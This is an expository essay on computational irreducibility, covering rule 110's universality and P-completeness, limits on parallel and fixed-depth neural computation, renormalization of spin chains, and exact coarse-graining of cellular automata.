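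The definition has no proved examples. Zwirn and Delahaye suggested rules 30 and 110 and some functions from arithmetic, but several of the arithmetic functions look doubtful. Zwirn noted in 2013 that a program can jump from 3ⁿ to 3²ⁿ by squaring, which also works for the powers of 2 on the original list. A program can also multiply the factors of n! in any order, without passing through the smaller factorials. The nth prime was another candidate, but mathematicians have long had ways to count the primes below a given number without listing them. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) restates the definition and still offers only candidates.

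### What is proved about rule 110

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of instructions and an unlimited tape to write on. Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning that for any Turing machine, there is a starting row from which rule 110 carries out the same computation. The proof uses a cyclic tag system, which holds a string of 0s and 1s and cycles through a fixed list of other strings. At each step, it deletes the first symbol of its own string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current string from the list to the end. As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains, Cook showed that one such system can simulate a universal Turing machine, and that rule 110 can simulate that system. The starting row has a middle section between two patterns that repeat forever to the left and right. Localised structures move through a regular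 background and carry out the computation by colliding.

The component rules can be simpler still. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) assigned rules 36, 37 and 5, in that order, to each successive group of three cells. Each rule alone soon settles into a pattern that stands still or oscillates. But if each 0 is written as 100 and each 1 as 000, three steps of the combined rules reproduce one step of rule 110 exactly. In simulations on rows of 256 or more blocks, 91 to 100 per cent of random starts settled into behaving like rule 110 throughout. Someone who could predict each of the three rules perfectly would therefore still find the combination as hard to predict as rule 110.

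Universality alone does not show how fast a system computes. Cook's construction for rule 110 at first seemed to need exponentially many steps to simulate a Turing machine, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later found a way to do it in polynomial time. The running times in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that rule 110 can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine in about t² log t steps of its own.

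This efficiency makes it possible to compare rule 110 with every problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly by many processors working in parallel. Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting rule 110 is P-complete when the number of steps to be predicted is comparable to the length of the input. If parallel processors could predict it in a small number of stages, they could also solve every problem in P in a small number of stages, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

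### Why universality does not rule out every shortcut

A universal automaton runs programs that are easy to predict as well as hard ones. Under rule 110, which is universal, an all-white row stays white forever and an all-black row turns white after one step. A more elaborate starting row might encode a program that counts to a billion and then writes a 1, and anyone who recognises the program can predict the 1 without simulating the count.

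A theorem given by Zwirn and Delahaye shows that no method can greatly speed up a universal machine on every input. Some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n². A universal machine can run the programs for all of them with little delay, so such a method would solve these problems faster than is possible. The theorem doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular input or a large family of inputs. Any single finite run has one, because the fastest program for it just prints the answer.

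For rule 110, the overhead of the encoding leaves even more room for a shortcut. Suppose a predictor could find the outcome of T steps in about √T time, whereas simulating them takes on the order of T² cell updates. A Turing machine's t steps become about t² log t steps of rule 110, so the predictor would take slightly longer than the Turing machine itself, which is no contradiction. P-completeness does not rule out such a predictor either. It is evidence against compressing a million steps into a few hundred parallel stages, but not against compressing them into a thousand.

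Some questions about a process's unlimited future are undecidable. Rule 110 has no built-in way to halt, but *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives an example from Cook's work. Given the middle section of the starting row, no program can determine in every case whether a certain moving structure, labelled F, will ever appear. Any particular step can still be computed by simulation.

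### Problems that more processors cannot speed up

Many neural networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so they can do many computations in parallel within each layer but only a limited number in sequence. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that this limit matters for reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems. They hypothesize that making a network wider is not enough for such tasks, and that further progress requires more sequential steps.

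The depth of a circuit measures the sequential part of a computation. It is the largest number of logic gates that a signal must pass through in sequence. A problem is parallel if circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input's length and a depth that grows as some power of the logarithm of that length. For an input of a million bits, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a depth of log² n would be about 400. A problem is inherently serial if it can be solved in polynomial time but is not parallel.

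Rule 102 can be predicted in parallel. A circuit can pick out the starting cells that matter and check whether an odd number of them are 1s. If it has gates that output the majority value of their inputs, it needs only a few layers for any number of steps. Finding the output of a given logic circuit for a given input is the standard example of a problem thought to be serial. Each gate is easy to evaluate once its inputs are known, but there is no obvious way to skip ahead. This problem is P-complete, as is predicting rule 110.

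Liu and colleagues classify four kinds of task as serial: cellular automata, the mechanics of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. For mechanics, they rely on a design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli in which billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can carry out any computation, so predicting where the balls will be is at least as hard as running the computation. For decisions, they construct problems in which finding even an approximately optimal choice is inherently serial. For mathematics, they compare school word problems to circuits in which each quantity depends on earlier ones.

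In video prediction, memory can replace some of these steps. If a model stores the position and speed of every object, it can compute the next frame by moving everything forward once. But if it does not store this information for a ball that rolls behind a screen, it has to go back to the last frame that showed the ball and work forward through all the collisions since. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason video generators often produce physically inconsistent results.

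A network of fixed depth cannot solve inherently serial problems in general because the number of sequential steps it takes does not grow with the problem. Earlier proofs show that constant-depth circuits can compute everything that transformers and several other common designs compute at fixed depth, fixed numerical precision and polynomial width. Extra width could in principle replace the missing depth, but the width needed may be exponential. Under rule 110, a cell's state after 50 steps can depend on 101 starting cells, so a table of answers for every combination of those cells would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries.

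A language model avoids this limit when it writes out its reasoning step by step. Each word or word fragment it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words or fragments can pass information through a million layers in sequence. It could predict rule 110 by writing out one row after another, as the networks of Finzi and colleagues did for rule 54.

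Repeating a computation doesn't always have this effect. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, begin with noise and remove it over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if each step uses a constant-depth network, the whole model can still solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, even with unlimited steps. This is because the process converges quickly, so a fixed number of steps comes close enough to the final answer. The proof assumes that the network is well trained and that the complexity of the output does not grow with the size of the problem.

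Experiments fit the hypothesis, but they are weaker evidence than the proofs. Liu and colleagues cite tests on four sets of mathematics problems in which one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among shorter chains of the same total length. In a simulated humanoid control task, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. These results show that extra sequential steps were a better use of computing than the alternatives tried, but not that the tasks have no efficient parallel solution.

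### The unproved assumption

It is not known whether any problem in P is inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume that some are, as most complexity theorists believe. If none were, every P-complete problem would have a fast parallel solution, including the prediction of rule 110. The limits on fixed-depth networks would hold if some problems in P were beyond constant-depth circuits, but Liu and colleagues also present this as a belief rather than a proven result.

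Some problems that look serial are not. Liu and colleagues suggest that a problem is probably serial if its obvious solution is a long chain of easy steps, each depending on the last. The determinant of a matrix is an exception. The usual method for finding it clears one column at a time, and each round uses the results of the previous one. But in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that circuits of additions and multiplications can find the determinant of an n-by-n matrix with a depth of about (log n)². The same is true of any polynomial that has an efficient circuit of this kind, provided its degree grows no faster than a power of n.

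Fortnow discusses a proof that Anthropic released in November 2026. It shows that the permanent, a quantity defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, has no efficient circuit of additions and multiplications. This is a rare proof that a shortcut does not exist. But ordinary computers also operate on individual bits, which may make them much more powerful, and Fortnow writes that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes of problems. The serial assumption is a claim about two of those classes, so it remains unproved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026), he writes that to separate P from NP, the better-known problem, a proof has to show that every possible efficient method fails. Proving the serial assumption would likewise require showing that every shallow circuit fails.

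Many results about missing shortcuts relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was widely believed. It held that the time needed to decide whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on up to three variables, must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

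### Typical cases, stored results and partial answers

Even if the serial assumption is true, it applies only to exact answers on the hardest inputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method might handle most practical cases or give good enough approximations. Proving that a problem is P-complete or a system is universal doesn't show how common the hard cases are.

Repetition can make a particular run easier to predict than the worst case. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) discusses Hashlife, Bill Gosper's algorithm for the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a grid, where each cell's next value depends on itself and its eight neighbours. An 8-by-8 block of cells therefore determines its own central 4-by-4 square two steps later. A 16-by-16 block determines its central 8-by-8 square four steps later, and each further doubling of the width doubles the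 number of steps. Hashlife stores these results and looks them up when the same block appears again. It can skip enormous numbers of steps on a highly repetitive pattern, even though the Game of Life is also universal. It saves little on a disorderly pattern, where few blocks recur.

More generally, Sunehag argues that the work needed for a prediction depends on what the predictor has already stored. A chess program with a table of solved endgames can immediately answer a question that would otherwise take a long search. Building the table takes work too, but the program can reuse it for all later questions. Wolfram compares a process with a predictor that starts from nothing, which leaves out this reuse.

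Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility, however one interprets it, rules out only prediction that meets the strictest standards. If it means that no program can decide every question about a system's unlimited future, several programs might still settle large families of cases. If it means that finding the exact answer is intractable, approximate answers may be easy to find. For example, computer scientists have fast methods for finding good routes through many cities, but no efficient way to find the shortest one.

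Zwirn's definition is open to a different objection, because it only concerns how running time grows in the long run. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of bacteria that double in number every generation. One program adds the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations. Another doubles the total once per generation, but wastes many operations each time. The second program is far faster in the long run, yet for up to about ten generations the first finishes sooner and could be used to predict the second.

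A shortcut can exist mathematically without saving any steps in practice. OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best proved speed tries every possibility for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

Tabatabaei Ghomi also points out that scientists judge predictions by degree. On one common score for weather forecasts, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Two forecasters who are each right on 60 per cent of days score 0.48 if they claim 60 per cent confidence and 0.66 if they claim 90 per cent. No real forecast is perfectly precise or extends indefinitely, so a proof that perfect prediction is impossible would not show that a system is unpredictable in the ordinary sense. Tabatabaei Ghomi is arguing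 against philosophers who define emergent phenomena as the products of irreducible processes. If they require perfect prediction, every natural phenomenon counts as emergent, but if they accept less, a phenomenon produced by an irreducible process may still be predictable.

This is a strong objection to equating irreducibility with unpredictability, but a lenient standard does not make every process predictable. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient program can predict their next bit noticeably better than guessing, for typical seeds as well as the worst ones. Neither P-completeness nor Zwirn's definition guarantees this degree of unpredictability, and nobody has proved it for rule 30 or rule 110.

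A forecaster can also try to predict less detail. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that merging neighbouring cells can turn rule 110 into a much simpler rule. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes from cases like this that irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables.

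## How large-scale behaviour can be predictable when small-scale behaviour is not

The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules moving chaotically, yet a short law relates its pressure, volume and temperature. *Mastering Uncertainty* uses this example to argue that a system's predictability depends on the level of description. Testing that idea requires a way to derive coarse rules from detailed ones. Physicists can do this with renormalization, in which they merge some of the details, work out what rules the merged description follows, and repeat. For a chain of magnetic spins, a few lines of algebra give those rules exactly.

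### Removing every second spin

Each spin sᵢ in the chain points up (+1) or down (−1) and tends to point the same way as its two neighbours. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K s₁s₂ + K s₂s₃ + …), where the coupling K is larger at lower temperatures. At K = 0 the spins are independent and equally likely to point up or down, and at infinite K they all point the same way.

To remove the spin s₂, add up the contributions from its two possible values:

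e^{K(s₁ + s₃)} + e^{−K(s₁ + s₃)} = 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)).

This is 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ has the same effect if e^{2K′} = cosh 2K, which is equivalent to

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

Removing every second spin therefore leaves a chain of the same kind with a weaker coupling. A coupling of 1 becomes 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11.

Each spin in the chain matches the one before it with probability (1 + tanh K)/2, or 88 per cent for K = 1. Each removal doubles the distance between neighbouring spins, and the chance that neighbours agree falls to 79, 67 and then 56 per cent. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) shows that this step leaves only two couplings unchanged, zero and infinity, which are its fixed points. At any temperature above absolute zero, the coupling is finite and shrinks towards zero,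 so distant spins are independent. The chain therefore has no phase transition, meaning no temperature at which it abruptly becomes magnetised.

Renormalization also distinguishes details that matter at large scales from those that don't. Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021), in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, describe a system near a fixed point by how far its interactions deviate from those of the fixed point. A deviation is irrelevant if it shrinks to zero with repeated steps, relevant if it grows without limit, and marginal if it approaches a constant. For example, if the couplings along a chain alternate between 0.5 and 2, removing every second spin leaves a uniform coupling of 0.48, so the alternation vanishes in one step. But in a chain so cold that only one neighbouring pair in a million has opposite spins, the proportion of such pairs roughly doubles at each step,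 and after twenty steps it is 44 per cent. Systems with very different details can therefore behave alike at large scales, if their differences are irrelevant and they approach the same fixed point.

### Two dimensions and the cost of approximation

On a square grid, each spin has four neighbours. Adding up the contributions from its two values gives 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)), which depends on whether the neighbours all agree, split three to one, or split two and two. A coupling between adjacent survivors can't reproduce all these cases. Removing every second spin in a chequerboard pattern therefore creates a coupling between diagonal neighbours and another that involves four spins at once:

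| Coupling after one step | Formula | Value for K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent spins | ¼ ln cosh 4K | 0.33 |
| Diagonal neighbours | ⅛ ln cosh 4K | 0.17 |
| Four spins of a square | ⅛ ln cosh 4K − ½ ln cosh 2K | −0.05 |

Each further step creates more couplings, and *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) explains that no finite list of couplings is strictly consistent. Physicists therefore have to drop some, and the answer depends on which ones they drop. *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) shows that if they keep only the coupling between adjacent spins, a single step gives no fixed point between zero and infinity. The coupling then always shrinks, as in the chain, which wrongly implies that a two-dimensional magnet has no phase transition.

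Maris and Kadanoff instead added the diagonal coupling to the adjacent one and ignored the four-spin coupling, which gives K′ = ⅜ ln cosh 4K. This has a fixed point at 0.507. Applying the formula repeatedly takes a coupling of 0.45 down to 0.43 and then 0.39, and one of 0.55 up to 0.57 and then 0.60. Couplings on either side move away from the fixed point, so it marks a phase transition. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) obtains the same value and compares it with the exact transition temperature, which corresponds to a coupling of about 0.44. The approximation correctly predicts a phase transition but places it at a coupling about 15 per cent too high.

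Later methods control the error better. They represent the grid as a tensor network, a set of linked numerical tables, and merge neighbouring tables. *Three-dimensional real space renormalization group with well-controlled approximations* (2024) explains that this gives a natural measure of the error, and *Renormalization group on tensor networks* (2026) describes versions whose accuracy researchers can improve systematically. But a good set of coarse interactions may not exist. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal, in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, prove that at low temperatures in two or more dimensions, the averages of blocks of spins can have statistics that no ordinary set of interactions would produce.

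### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

Renormalizing a magnet gives the statistics of its spins, whereas predicting a cellular automaton means finding how a particular row will change. Israeli and Goldenfeld adapted the method to this problem in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), and developed it further in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They divide the row into blocks of N cells and use a projection P to turn each block into one coarse cell. A second automaton, B, is a coarse-graining of the first, A, if

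P(A run for N steps on a row) = B run for one step on P(that row)

for every possible starting row. Someone who wants only the coarse picture can then coarse-grain the starting row and run B, without ever running A. This is an exact form of closure, because the coarse row determines its own future.

A block and its two neighbours contain 3N cells, which is enough to determine the block's contents N steps later, so the condition can be tested by checking a finite number of cases. If P gives two sets of three neighbouring blocks the same three values, it must also give their middle blocks the same value N steps later. If any pair of sets violates this, the projection fails, because B would have to give two different outputs for the same input. P must also discard some information, but it must not give every block the same value, because it would then pass the check for any automaton.

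The check works for rule 102, in which a cell becomes 1 exactly when it differs from its right-hand neighbour. Each coarse cell represents a block of two cells and is 1 when they differ. After two steps, each cell is the exclusive-or (⊕) of its original value and that of the cell two places to its right, so a block (a, b) followed by (c, d) becomes (a ⊕ c, b ⊕ d). Its new coarse value is a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ d, which is the exclusive-or of the two old coarse values, a ⊕ b and c ⊕ d. The coarse cells therefore also follow rule 102, just as the model of a magnet at a fixed point is unchanged by coarse-graining.

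Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for projections in two ways. First, they tried every projection onto 0 and 1. For blocks of size N there are 2^(2^N) − 2 of these, which is 14 for blocks of two, 254 for blocks of three and 65,534 for blocks of four, the largest size they could search this way. The second method allows more than two coarse values and is designed to lose as little information as possible. They started by merging two kinds of block. If the check then failed because two outputs differed, they merged those outputs too, and continued until the check succeeded or every block had merged into one. Trying every starting pair always finds a coarse-graining with blocks of that size, if one exists.

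With these methods, they coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. They never found a simple rule that became complex when coarse-grained, so they proposed ranking rules by which other rules they can be coarse-grained into. *Bulking II* (Delorme, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2010) gives a more formal theory of this kind of ranking, which compares automata after rescaling their patterns in space and time.

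### How rule 146 becomes rule 128

Rule 146 is in class 3 and looks random. A cell becomes 1 if the three cells that determine it are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. Rule 128 is in class 1, and a cell becomes 1 only if all three cells are 1. If we group the cells of rule 146 into blocks of three and replace each block with one coarse cell, which is 1 only when the block is 111, the coarse cells follow rule 128.

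This is because rule 146 can produce three 1s in a row only from five 1s a step earlier. Call the five earlier cells v, w, x, y and z. The triples vwx, wxy and xyz must each be 111, 100 or 001. If wxy were 100, vwx would end in 10, which no allowed triple does. If wxy were 001, xyz would begin with 01, which is also impossible. So w, x and y are all 1, and then v and z must be 1 as well.

Applying this three times shows that a block of three 1s must come from nine 1s three steps earlier. Conversely, nine 1s shrink to seven, then five, then three. A coarse cell is therefore 1 after three steps exactly when it and both its coarse neighbours were 1, which is rule 128. The same kind of projection would not work with blocks of two, because 1001 also produces 11.

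Rule 128 makes the long-run behaviour of the coarse row easy to predict. A long run of 1s loses one coarse cell from each end per coarse step, so its length determines when it disappears. But a random starting row has few such runs, because only one block in eight starts as 111. The proportion falls to one in 512 after three steps of rule 146, and to about one in two million after nine. Once the last run of three 1s in the underlying row has gone, no new one can form, and that row follows rule 18, which differs from rule 146 only in what it does with 111. Israeli and Goldenfeld count rule 18 among the complex rules. The coarse description is exact, but it soon consists almost entirely of 0s, while the underlying cells continue to look random.

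### Losing detail that matters and detail that does not

Rule 146 also has coarse-grainings that keep almost all of its detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld found two pairs of six-cell blocks whose members always lead to the same later row. Merging each pair reduces the 64 kinds of block to 62, and the resulting automaton still shows all of rule 146's long-run behaviour. With eleven-cell blocks, they eliminated 652 of the 2,048 kinds. They call the lost detail irrelevant. Removing it saves some computation but leaves an automaton as complex as the original.

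The step from rule 146 to rule 128 loses relevant detail. Changing a few cells in a block that is not 111 can alter an ever-growing region of the later fine row, but none of these changes appear in the coarse row. Only coarse-graining that loses relevant detail can turn a complex rule into a simple one. "Relevant" has a slightly different meaning in the physics of magnets, where a relevant deviation grows from scale to scale and must be kept in a coarse description. In a cellular automaton, relevant detail affects the fine cells for a long time, but a coarse description can sometimes omit it.

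Rule 184, a simple traffic model, shows that a coarse view can lose relevant detail and still be useful. Each 1 is a car on a one-lane road, and it moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of two and record only how many cars each block contains. Suppose a block has one car and the block behind it is empty. Two steps later, the car will still be in its block if the block ahead was full, and will have left otherwise, whichever of the two cells it started in. The three possible counts correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam, and they follow an exact rule of their own.

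### What the 240 successes include

Although rule 110 is universal, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it into rule 0, which makes every cell 0 after one step. They used blocks of five cells, giving the block 01010 a coarse value of 1 and every other block a 0. This works because rule 110 can never produce 01010. The middle 0 would have to come from 111, 100 or 000, and each of these makes the required values on one side of it impossible. The coarse row is therefore all 0s after the first step and stays that way.

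Israeli and Goldenfeld call a system predictable if it has any computationally reducible coarse-graining, "however trivial", so they count rule 110 as predictable. But this coarse-graining of rule 110 predicts only that one pattern will never appear, not what the rule does instead. Their definition is therefore too broad to show that irreducibility seldom matters.

Missing patterns account for most of the 240 successes. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, point out that an automaton reduces to rule 0 exactly when some block never occurs after the first steps. Wolfram, in *Surjectivity and injectivity*, counts exactly 30 elementary rules that can produce every possible row, and so have no missing blocks. The other 226 all reduce to rule 0 if the blocks are large enough. This divides the 256 rules as follows:

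| Kind of rule | Number | Coarse-graining |
|---|---|---|
| Some block never occurs | 226 | At least to rule 0 |
| Every block can occur, and the new value depends only on whether certain cells contain an odd or even number of 1s | 14 | To a rule of the same kind |
| Every other rule in which all blocks can occur | 16 | None found |

The 14 rules in the second row, which include rule 102, already had shortcuts. Some of the 226, including rules 146 and 184, also have more informative coarse-grainings. But the figure of 240 does not measure how often complex behaviour becomes usefully predictable at a larger scale.

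Leaving out patterns that a rule can't produce can still save some computing. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the proportion of blocks that rule 110 can't produce grows steadily with block size. With blocks of 21 cells, a table of the rule's behaviour without these blocks needs only about 3 per cent of the full table's entries. This saving is fixed at each block size, though, and doesn't make the rule reducible.

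Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked for better examples among other universal automata. One, designed by Albert and Culik, has 14 values per cell and leaves part of its rule table unspecified. When they filled the gaps by leaving cells unchanged, they obtained a coarse version with four values in which nothing ever changes. It shows where three kinds of persistent structure are, which is more informative than a row of 0s, though this result depends on how they filled in the table. Another of their examples runs rule 110 and rule 128 side by side in the same cells without interacting. Ignoring the rule 110 half leaves rule 128, but this shows only that a predictable part can exist alongside an unpredictable one.

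A stricter test would compare how much information different coarse-grainings keep about the process. In *Neutral Emergence and Coarse Graining Cellular Automata*, Weeks develops a measure of how good a coarse-graining is and uses it to search for better ones automatically. The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 would score badly on any measure of retained information, because a row that is always 0 has zero entropy.

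### The sixteen resistant rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain 16 elementary rules, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, or 0 and 1 swapped, or both. They suspected that they lacked the computing power to find the right projections, but could not rule out a deeper reason.

Faster algorithms have since extended the search. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. This is expected because larger blocks give more chances for a missing pattern. Song and Grochow looked for coarse-grainings between every pair of elementary rules, with blocks of up to seven cells. Blocks of seven have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ projections, and checking them all at one per millisecond would take about 10²⁸ years.

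Song and Grochow avoided most of this work by choosing the projection one block at a time. For example, when they tried to turn rule 196 into rule 192 with blocks of two, they began by giving 00 the value 0 and 01 the value 1. Rule 196 leaves the row 000100 unchanged, so the middle coarse cell should stay 1, but rule 192 turns a lone 1 into 0. This contradiction eliminates every projection that begins with those two choices. Their program also filled in any values that earlier choices forced.

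The search ran on a laptop and found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six. Of these, 32 reduce a rule to a constant row, and the rest lead to rules that leave the row unchanged, shift it, flip every cell at each step, or shrink runs of one colour. Blocks of seven added no new pairs of rules. The search found no coarse-graining for any of the 16 resistant rules, and Song and Grochow left open whether one exists and how to prove it if none does.

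Rule 30 cannot be coarse-grained, at any block size, by merging blocks whose differences eventually stop affecting the row. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) proves that if two rows differ in a finite number of cells, rule 30 never makes them the same. The cell just to the right of the rightmost difference has a different left neighbour in each row, but its other two inputs are the same. Those two inputs decide whether rule 30 keeps or flips the left neighbour's value, so the cell will differ at the next step, and the rightmost difference keeps moving right forever. Replacing a block with a different one therefore always has a lasting effect on the row, so no two blocks can be merged in this way. The same argument, with left and right exchanged in some cases, covers all 16 resistant rules.

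Any coarse-graining of rule 30 would therefore have to discard relevant detail. It also could not reduce rule 30 to rule 0, because rules of this kind can produce every row, according to a theorem cited in *Structural Properties of Non-Linear Cellular Automata* (2025). These two results exclude using the most common ways of coarse-graining the other rules on rule 30, but they don't exclude a projection that keeps some large-scale feature of rule 30 and ignores everything else.

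Exact coarse-graining also seems to be harder in systems that never lose information. *Renormalisation of Quantum Cellular Automata* (2024) studies the quantum version of these automata, whose steps are reversible. In the simplest one-dimensional case, which merges two cells into one and two steps into one, most automata have no exact coarse-graining. The exceptions are those in which information stays in place or moves unchanged. The paper suggests this may be because such small cells offer few choices of what to discard, so larger cells might be easier to coarse-grain. Costa and De Melo, in *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata*, report a similar difficulty for simple models of gases. In their examples, coarse-graining lost information related to the number of particles, and it was hard to find a coarse version that still followed a deterministic rule.

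### Do almost all rules simplify?

In 2006 Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. For an elementary rule, a table of how blocks of four cells change over four steps takes 16,384 bits. But a short program, the same for every rule, can generate the table from the original rule's eight bits. As the blocks get larger, the table grows enormously while its shortest description stays about the same length. They conjectured that such a regular table will usually have a valid projection.

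They had good evidence that this regularity helps. About a third of the elementary rules have a coarse-graining with blocks of two and a projection onto 0 and 1, compared with about one in 16 million randomly filled tables of the same size.

Israeli and Goldenfeld could not prove the conjecture, so they tested it in two experiments. In the first, they generated 10,000 random automata for each combination of block size and number of cell values, and looked for missing blocks. The share with at least one missing block approached 100 per cent as block size increased. When cells could take more values, the blocks had to be larger and the share rose more suddenly. Wolfram's counts also suggest that automata without missing blocks are rare. They make up 30 of the 256 elementary rules, but only 141,884 of the 4.3 billion rules that use two neighbours on each side. It is therefore plausible that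 almost all automata reduce to rule 0, though this simplification is trivial.

The second experiment tested the conjecture more directly, using random rule tables generated from short descriptions. Tables with shorter descriptions were more likely to have a valid projection, even when the projection had to send half of the cell values to 0 and half to 1. Many of the tables with valid projections behaved in complex ways, so the result was not just due to simple rules. But dividing the values equally does not guarantee an informative coarse rule. If half the values never occur after the first step, a projection can send those to 1 and the rest to 0, which again gives a row of 0s.

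A table's behaviour can be hard to predict even when the table has a short description, as with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The tables for rule 30 are as compressible as those for any other elementary rule, but they have no missing blocks at any size and no known coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiments make it likely that most automata have some exact coarse-graining, but they don't show that most complex automata have one that predicts anything people would want to know.

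### Easy steps with an uncomputable destination

Even when each coarse-graining step is easy to carry out, it may be impossible to determine where the steps lead. Watson and colleagues prove this for a quantum system on a square grid whose sites interact only with their neighbours. The strength of the interactions depends on a number that encodes the input to a computer program.

The system's lowest-energy state contains a pattern of nested squares of ever larger sizes. The top edge of each square holds a record of the program running, and larger squares have room for longer runs. The interactions add an energy penalty if the program halts. If it never halts, no square incurs the penalty, and an infinitely large system can absorb arbitrarily small amounts of energy. If it does halt, every square above a certain size incurs the penalty. The total penalty then grows with the area of the grid,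 and the system enters a different phase, in which there is a minimum amount of energy it can absorb.

Watson and colleagues construct a renormalization step for this system that a computer can carry out efficiently and that preserves the phase. Repeating the step always leads to one of two fixed points, one for each phase. If the program never halts, one of the parameters is −2^k after k steps, following an initial period. If the program halts, the parameter follows the same sequence until the blocks are large enough to contain the whole run, after which a positive term that grows like 4^k appears and eventually dominates. No algorithm can determine in every case which fixed point the system will reach, because such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

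The unpredictability in the system that Watson and colleagues study differs from chaos, which also occurs in some renormalization flows. In a chaotic flow, small differences between two starting points grow exponentially, so measuring the starting point more accurately allows a longer forecast. In Watson and colleagues' system, two starting points can stay close together for longer than any algorithm can predict, even from their exact values, and then suddenly separate.

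The system is artificial, built to contain a computer, and the undecidable question is about an infinite grid. Anyone can calculate the result of a given number of steps. But the proof shows that repeated coarse-graining is not guaranteed to reveal a system's large-scale behaviour, even when every step is easy to calculate and both possible outcomes are simple. Following the parameter for a thousand steps might not reveal whether it will ever change direction.

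## When a process separates into parts that can be predicted separately

Coarse-graining makes a process easier to predict by discarding detail everywhere. Dividing the process into modules is another approach, and it keeps the detail. The social scientist Herbert Simon argued in the early 1960s that complex systems in nature can usually be divided this way, because their parts are connected in only limited ways. Later researchers worked out the exact conditions under which an observer can keep a separate belief about each part.

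### Strong links within parts and weak links between them

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each part. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Cubicles in the same room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, but temperature differences between rooms take days to even out.

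A small version has four cubicles in a row, with 1 and 2 in one room and 3 and 4 in the other. The table shows how fast each cubicle's temperature moves towards another's, in degrees per hour for each degree of difference:

| Cubicle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 20, 14 and 16 degrees, so the rooms average 25 and 15. After three hours, the two cubicles in each room differ by only about a tenth of a degree, but the room averages still differ by 9.5 degrees. This gap shrinks by about 2 per cent an hour and takes nearly ten days to fall below a tenth of a degree. If we ignored the second room, our prediction of the first room's average three hours ahead would be off by about a quarter of a degree.

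Simon concludes that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only through aggregate quantities, such as a room's average temperature. Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, show that such a system can be treated as a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system with one variable per subsystem. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict temperatures throughout the building. The room average is then both a coarse description of the room and the only input the other room's module needs.

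When a matrix describes each system, effects stay in proportion to their causes. But ignoring weak links between parts causes larger errors in a chaotic system, because small influences grow. If differences double every hour, an influence of one part in a million becomes as large as everything else in about twenty hours.

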